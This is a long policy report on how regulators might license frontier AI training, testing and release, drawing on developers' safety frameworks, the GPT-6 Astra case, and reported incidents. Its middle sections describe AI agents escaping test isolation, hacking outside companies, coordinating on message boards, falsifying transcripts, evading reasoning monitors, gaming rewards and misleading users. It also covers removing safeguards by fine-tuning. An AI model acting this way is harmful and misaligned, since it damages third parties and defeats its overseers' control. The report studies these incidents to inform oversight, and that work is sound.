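OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a Critical model could help an expert develop a new, highly dangerous weapon.

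In OpenAI's framework, a High rating roughly restricts deployment and a Critical rating restricts development, but the detailed rules overlap. OpenAI must protect a High model's weights from theft even during development. If the model is rated High in hacking, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, partly because it might defeat the systems that monitor it. For a model rated High in speeding up AI research, the framework lists only security controls.

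A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it did so. It also expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. The process can start again if OpenAI changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by offering fine-tuning or publishing the weights.

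### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set separate standards for deployment and security. The deployment standard dealt with misuse by customers, and the security standard dealt with theft of the weights, so a model could need strong security even if Anthropic never sold it. Anthropic also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

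Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, in force since February 2026, centers on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic still checks its models for particular dangerous abilities, as when it assessed how much Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a weapon. But it dropped its firm promise to pause, and would now continue if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to less careful rivals. A licensing law would ease that problem by making every developer it covers wait.

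Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets what the company calls critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of the levels for misuse. That version also extended the review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Researchers could presumably start using such a model on a small scale without this review.

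| Threshold | What it restricts | Who decides | Must training pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Release; for hacking, also large-scale internal use | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group | No, but security controls apply during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Development and release | The same | Yes, until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Deployment and the security of the weights | Anthropic's leaders | Not if Anthropic lacks a significant lead |
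| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Release; for AI research, also large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies | Possibly, but not automatically |

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

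OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and let the rest continue. It disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training on practice tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

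On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. The announcement also judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI made the model generally available as GPT-6 Astra, but only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work.

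Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its own rule, partly because the framework does not require it to publish its specification of Critical safeguards. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all further development of Astra until it had specified those safeguards, but it continued. However, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and the new controls may have been the required specification. The framework also requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but does not define how likely that must be.

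Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI appears not to have published the promised revision by early December, three months after it released a Critical model.

OpenAI's evidence for release came largely from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent and no other safeguard stepped in, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be:

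1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

The real figure should be lower because OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. A regulator would need results from testing all the layers together against persistent attackers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed another weakness. Astra was better than Sol at respecting limits on what it was allowed to do, but it was also better at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade those monitors while sabotaging a task, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concluded that the model's better behaviour and the monitoring were enough together. An independent reviewer might have reached the same conclusion, but OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

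An outside review would have had to start early to avoid delaying Astra's launch. If the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act had started on the date of the Critical designation, Astra could not have launched before October. Even if it had started on 7 August, it would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual launch. Officials would have had to review the model's abilities first, because OpenAI was still changing the safeguards.

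OpenAI has since sold such models despite the Critical rating. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates as Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says the model helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The customers are security researchers, who need to find such flaws before criminals do.

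### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model wrote better and handled complex jobs by itself, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, or continued a task when it should have asked first. It also used outside tools when this could be risky.

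OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model (the model before post-training) in future GPT-6 models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that this would involve further reinforcement learning. He also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case is therefore weak evidence that safety frameworks stop releases, but it does show that a developer will sometimes give up a finished product because of late test results.

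It also shows how little a refusal of release might cost. The imagined run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP uses about $67 million of computing. If that includes post-training, and post-training takes the 10% to 20% of compute that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a developer that discarded the post-training and kept the base model would lose about $7 million to $13 million. It would also lose sales while it redid the post-training, which could matter more. Still, the objection that a late refusal wastes the whole training budget looks weaker if the developer can repair the model.

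A regulator that refuses release would have to state which models the refusal covers. If it covers only the version under review, the developer can retrain the base model and apply again. That is sensible if the fault came from post-training, but a fault in the base model could return in every later version. Compute thresholds would not help distinguish the attempts, because repeating the post-training on the imagined model would take at most 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below both California's threshold and the European Commission's one-third threshold for outside modifiers.

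Refusing release also does not prevent internal use, but a developer can restrict that separately, as OpenAI has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staff trial of a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused staff access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access.

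By November OpenAI was describing its process as three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring the model and isolating it, including by denying it live internet access. Once staff or customers use the model for real work, isolation is no longer practical, and safety depends more on the model's behaviour. This arrangement suits separate approvals better than a single one, because showing that a developer can contain a model is little evidence of how the model will behave with customers. A compliance document that OpenAI wrote for Californian and European law is narrower and covers internal use in only some cases.

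### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

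Researchers often treat safety cases as a tool for deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) do in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also applies them to decisions about development. A safety case for training would mainly have to show that the developer can contain the model, notice misbehaviour and stop the run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the planned safeguards. OpenAI would check the practice tasks for ones that reward cheating, and track whether the model can tell when somebody is testing it. It would use the strongest available versions of the model to attack its isolation, so that engineers can repair the gaps. It would keep unalterable records of what the model did, and a system would automatically pause the run if it detected something serious.

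The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the main training run before it or either kind of deployment after it. The start of reinforcement learning could still be a good time for a public body to make a decision. Reasoning models, which Caputo and colleagues consider the hardest to forecast, get much of their ability from this stage, and testers can examine the base model before it begins. The body could approve the main run based largely on the developer's security, then require a safety case before reinforcement learning, where forecasts are least reliable.

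Such a case can still be wrong. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a configuration flaw, even though the company had tightened the model's isolation that summer. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Approval of a training run would therefore need to include rules for stopping the run, however good the case looked at the start.

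### What a regulator could copy

OpenAI's two levels would be simple to turn into licence conditions. If the developer forecast that the imagined model would reach High, the training licence could require security against theft and leave safeguards against misuse to the release decision. If the developer forecast Critical, the regulator would want to see the containment plan before the run began. Developers have a reason to forecast High instead of Critical, so the model would have to be reclassified if tests at checkpoints during the run showed that it belonged in the higher level.

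The idea also appears outside OpenAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance, with safeguards for each, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place.

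A regulator would need clearer triggers than OpenAI's. The company took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a Critical designation, and its framework let it decide how much work could continue in the meantime. A template in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* addresses this gap. If a developer cannot show with reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a hazardous ability, it must apply safeguards as if the model had that ability, and halt development and deployment as needed until the safeguards are in place.

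METR's template also separates development from deployment. Security must be ready before the developer builds a model that reaches a threshold. For help with chemical or biological weapons, safeguards against misuse must be ready before external deployment. For a model that could automate AI research, internal deployment needs its own safety case, showing, for example, that the model will not sabotage safety work. Before training its leading model further, the developer must write another safety case, which an outside body must approve. METR warns that these measures may not be adequate for companies at the frontier, because it wrote the template for developers that are still behind the frontier.

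METR would require a full evaluation at least every six months, and for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as the raw number of operations. If algorithms need a third of the computation each year, as the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite implies, a successor trained a year after the imagined model would reach four times its effective compute with:

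4 × (1.2 × 10^26) ÷ 3 = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is only a third more raw compute than the original run, so a rule based on compute alone would treat the two models as nearly the same size.

The evidence OpenAI requires in its reports is also worth copying. The report on abilities has to reflect what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use a version that rarely refuses requests. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model first, since outsiders will be able to. The report on safeguards has to list each way the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, what would prevent it and how well that works. Meeting these requirements takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors.

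The thresholds are harder for a regulator to adopt. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, while the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion in property damage. A regulator that copied OpenAI's thresholds could therefore miss many disasters that meet the Act's definition, although OpenAI says its other safety work covers smaller harms.

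OpenAI has also loosened its rules before. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. It ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the 2025 revision let OpenAI consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Under that exception, the revised text allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and requires it to announce the change and stay more careful than the rival.

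OpenAI also largely judges its own compliance. It brings in outside testers when it thinks a deployment warrants them, and its leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendation. Even basic facts about the process can be in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the decisions on Astra, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records OpenAI's reply that the team remains. A licensing body could require the company to name the people responsible and interview them.

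These are good reasons not to accept a developer's framework as a substitute for regulation, but weaker reasons to ignore its contents. The Astra case tested the framework's rules, whereas a new statute would be untested. It showed that the rules lacked a standard for Critical models and that their trigger was vague. A legislature could keep the stages and reports, set its own thresholds and give the final decision to a public body. Developers could still propose changes as the technology develops, but a company with a model close to a threshold could no longer change that threshold by itself.

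## Whether serious harm can occur before release

A release approval can prevent only the harm that follows release. If a model can seriously harm outsiders during training or testing, regulating release alone would require another rule to deal with that harm, and the case for a training licence is stronger. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

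### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, during hacking tests of an experimental OpenAI model that the company never intended to release and only a few of its researchers used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards, was also tested. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do. They ran as agents, copies of a model that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but some got onto the internet through previously unknown software flaws and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face.

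According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

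OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but the responders on duty advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

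OpenAI then shut down the experimental model and restricted access to its weights. It now isolates risky work more strictly and monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, the earliest in April, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January. All four happened in tests that Anthropic runs before releasing models. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

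Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and appears to be the one described in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, in which a model gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and opened a person's private data.

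Anthropic paused its hacking tests after finding the first cases. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new conditions for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organisations must check the isolation before every test, confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor the test so that they can stop it.

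The other two developers have disclosed less. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had got online through a misconfigured test and hacked a company. Google confirmed on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The timeline does not record whether customers could already use the versions involved, or what either company changed afterwards.

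### Harm during training

The OpenAI model that got online on 20 September was still in training and had not reached any customer. The incident led to the company's 11-day pause. No damage to outsiders is publicly known.

Earlier activity had affected more people. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour during training and testing. Some models had bypassed access controls or posted unwanted material on other people's sites, and OpenAI had to remove user images from hosting sites. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) describes agents in training that exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks.

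Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal another intrusion, according to the Associated Press. On 18 June an agent entered a government portal for health statistics, and the public learned of it in late September. The government found that the agent accessed no personal information. It is unclear whether the agent was in training or in a test.

OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has seen milder signs of the same problem. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks.

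### The developer's own use

The long-horizon model whose internal deployment OpenAI paused did much less damage. OpenAI reported on 20 July that this unreleased model had got around its restrictions and posted results to a public GitHub page, although it had been told to post them only on the company's messaging system. This happened during an internal evaluation, not in ordinary staff use. The direct consequences were closer to those of a leak than an attack, since outsiders saw the results and built on them.

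Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the new safeguards in the first several weeks.

A developer can also use a released model in ways that no customer would. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic changed its training. Approval to sell Haiku 4.5 would not necessarily have covered this use.

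### What the incidents can and cannot show

Unreleased models have harmed outsiders. In the Hugging Face case, most of the harm came from a model that would never have reached a release review. In the earlier hypothetical example, a quarter of a dangerous model's $40 billion of harm occurs before release. The real incidents show that this share can be above zero, but they are too small and too unusual to give a better estimate.

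These cases also reveal little about how often such harm happens. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That review missed the January case, and a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The Hugging Face attack differed because agents recruited one another, and about 58% of those that used the message board joined in. The number of developers involved is also misleading, since one testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases.

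It is even harder to tell whether a training approval would have prevented any of this. OpenAI started reinforcement learning on the experimental models in May and June. An approval limited to the main training run might already have been granted by then, before anyone had seen agents exchange messages. The causes are also unsettled. OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly looking for answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the test was scored. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work.

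An approval with continuing duties might have done more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and monitors can fail. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

Several of the incidents could have been prevented without a decision about either training or release. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its cases. A law could require anyone who tests a frontier model to meet conditions like those Anthropic now sets, and it would work equally well in a system that regulates only release and in one that licenses training.

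Good configuration would not always be enough. At Hugging Face, the models got past isolation that OpenAI had tested. In a test this summer, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also took unapproved actions online in one of the institute's tests, with no sign of any effect. Tests like these need limits on what the model may do online and someone who can stop it.

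### Research on internal deployment

Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) describe the wider concern in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders can see little of them.

The first scenario is loss of control. A developer uses a model with hidden flaws to do AI research, including work on the model's successors. The model could pass its flaws on to them, or weaken the tests meant to find those flaws, while research speeds up beyond what staff can check. In the second, the model does what the company wants, but the company could gain great economic or political power before governments notice.

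Stix and colleagues recommend that developers extend their safety frameworks to internal use, decide which staff may use a model and for what, and set up an internal board to oversee this. They also want developers to share information with governments and plan jointly for emergencies. In a related 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that testing just before release comes too late to guard against theft and internal misuse.

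Part of this has since happened. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The two scenarios remain untested. Anthropic's models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents went further by cooperating across tasks and researching how to falsify their own records.

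### Which laws reach internal use

California's frontier AI act covers internal use directly. A large developer's published framework must explain how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must give the state a quarterly summary, but may propose another reasonable schedule.

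The act targets much larger harm than anything that happened in 2026. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but most kinds of incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

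The Hugging Face case might qualify. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But OpenAI could argue that such small changes did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

European law covers less of this activity. An experimental model used by a few researchers is not essential to anyone else's product or service, so the European Commission's rule on internal use might not cover it until it harms somebody. In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend internal use, while the AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, would cover only systems offered to others.

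### Why strict rules could backfire

Critics of new restrictions can point out that the known damage was limited. No physical injuries are known, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Some industry critics blame poor security at the companies, which ordinary security rules could address. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after the first two disclosures that they did not establish an industry pattern, but added that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

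Luck helped limit the damage. When Anthropic reran its research model from points in the incident, the model kept attacking in most reruns. At Hugging Face, the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and could have used it to do more damage.

The stronger objection is that safety research needs dangerous models. Testers have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. Monitored use by staff exposed faults in OpenAI's long-horizon model that its tests had missed. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see whether learning to cheat makes a model more harmful. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. A law that banned developers from creating or using any model known to misbehave would have prevented that experiment.

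A narrower law could let the experiment go ahead under containment. Anthropic had another model simulate the results of every action, so the misbehaving model touched no real systems. A regulator could approve a laboratory's containment once instead of judging each such experiment. The regulator would need to inspect the isolation directly, because Anthropic and its testing partner had both mistakenly believed that their tests were offline.

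## When to decide on open weights and fine-tuning access

The timing of the decision matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a regulator that wrongly permits publication cannot correct the mistake. If a laboratory finds a flaw in its containment, it can fix it because it still holds the model.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

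In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a company can do with a model it hosts: watch for abuse, limit each customer's use, cut customers off, update the safeguards and shut the model down. Publishing the weights removes all of these options for every downloaded copy. A power to recall approved models would reach the developer's own service, but not those copies.

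Safeguards trained into a model remain in the downloaded weights, but a little more training can remove them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published in November, cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework together.

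Test results for the original model are therefore weak evidence about its altered versions. People can turn a model that passed its evaluation into versions that would have failed, and Toh and Jain point out that no one is required to test those versions before using them. Criminals also don't all need the skill to remove the safeguards because, as Tse and colleagues note, one capable team can remove them and publish the result for everyone else to download.

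Terms of use are a weak substitute. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Only 21.2% had documentation that mentioned an acceptable-use policy. About 61% used permissive open-source licences, which grant rights to modify and redistribute that are broad enough to override such a policy. Even where the terms are binding, a developer has few ways to find out who is breaking them. A regulator could approve a hosted service for medical research only and expect the developer to enforce the limit. The developer could do little to enforce the same limit on published weights, so the regulator's decision on publication is close to a choice between approving and refusing it outright.

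### What only the training run can settle

If the regulator waits until the model is finished to ask about publication, it has missed the chance to influence what the model learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether excluding dangerous material from a model's training data makes the model harder to misuse.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small language model in the last stage of training to identify and keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

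The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training, whereas attackers can usually defeat post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not undo the effect of filtering, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best post-training safeguards, which scrambles how a model processes harmful topics.

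The filtered models could still find an answer when the question came with a passage containing it, so an attacker who has the right papers, or a search tool that finds them, can get around the filter. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data without reliably making the model safer.

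It is a big step from these models to a frontier run. By the usual rule of thumb, each one took:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The imagined run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. A model of that size might infer some of the missing facts from the general science it learned. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Needing 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but think good training material could be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The public dataset they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

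OpenAI had less success with a weaker measure. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and finds no clear difference in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. A licence condition would therefore have to specify what the filter must remove and how testers will check, because "the developer filtered its data" could describe either experiment.

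Tse and colleagues recommend analysing both the choice of training data and the "safety gap" before development. The safety gap is the difference between how much a model can help a criminal when its safeguards are intact and how much it can help after somebody has removed them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should therefore consider the gap when it chooses the model's size. It might plan a smaller model for publication and keep the largest one on its own servers.

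Filtering makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines, because the model learns little virology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could recover some of that usefulness by letting trusted customers of its service connect the model to a library of the withheld material, since a filtered model can still use documents it is given. A developer that filters before the run can therefore decide later whether to release the weights or offer the model only as a service. If it decided to filter after the run, it would have to train again, at a computing cost of about $67 million for the imagined model.

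All this gives a regulator good reason to ask about publication before training, but not to promise permission then, because a filter can fail and nobody can tell whether it has until there is a model to test.

### Testing the weights that will go out

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, while keeping its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

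OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its closed model o3, which it had rated below its High threshold. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model. In hacking, it never beat o3, and without hints none of the models completed a simulated attack on a network. OpenAI concluded that publication might add slightly to the biological help already available but would not advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish.

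The extra training raised some biology scores a great deal but hardly changed the hacking scores, partly because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and so had no refusals to remove. Either result would have been hard to predict from the model's size and data, so a forecast would have been a poor substitute for this exercise.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models in their test, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI also tested its own product and acted on its own findings.

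A regulator could use the same method with an independent tester, but it should be careful with the standard. OpenAI gave a lot of weight to marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what is already available. If the regulator let each new model beat the best published one by up to three points on a test of dangerous biology, the best published model could score 30 points higher after ten releases, even though each step looked small. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this, and want developers to consider absolute risk too. A licensing body could do so by setting a ceiling that no published model may exceed, whatever competitors have released.

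### A presumption against publication

The arguments for deciding early and for deciding late are compatible if the training licence forbids publication by default and states how the developer can get the ban lifted.

Before the run, the developer of the imagined model would declare whether it may want to publish the weights. If so, it would submit its filtering plan and its estimate of the safety gap, and keep records of what the filter removed. After training, independent testers would fine-tune the model for harm, as OpenAI did. If the results were acceptable, the developer could offer the model as a service for a set period while it and the regulator watched for abuse and for abilities that the testers had missed. The regulator would decide on publication only after that period. A developer that had declared no interest in publishing could still change its mind, but it would have less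 evidence to offer.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for something similar in principle, that developers should open models in tiers as they demonstrate safety. It objects that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. A green model must pose an acceptable risk even after malicious fine-tuning. Their framework is voluntary, and Z.AI has a commercial interest in showing that careful publication is possible.

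Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through a service, and the company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

The French developer Mistral followed a similar order in October 2026 with Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion parameters, like the imagined model. It opened a preview through its service on 6 October and announced that the weights would follow on the 27th, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that Mistral had released the weights after three weeks of extra training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral says it drew on feedback from the preview.

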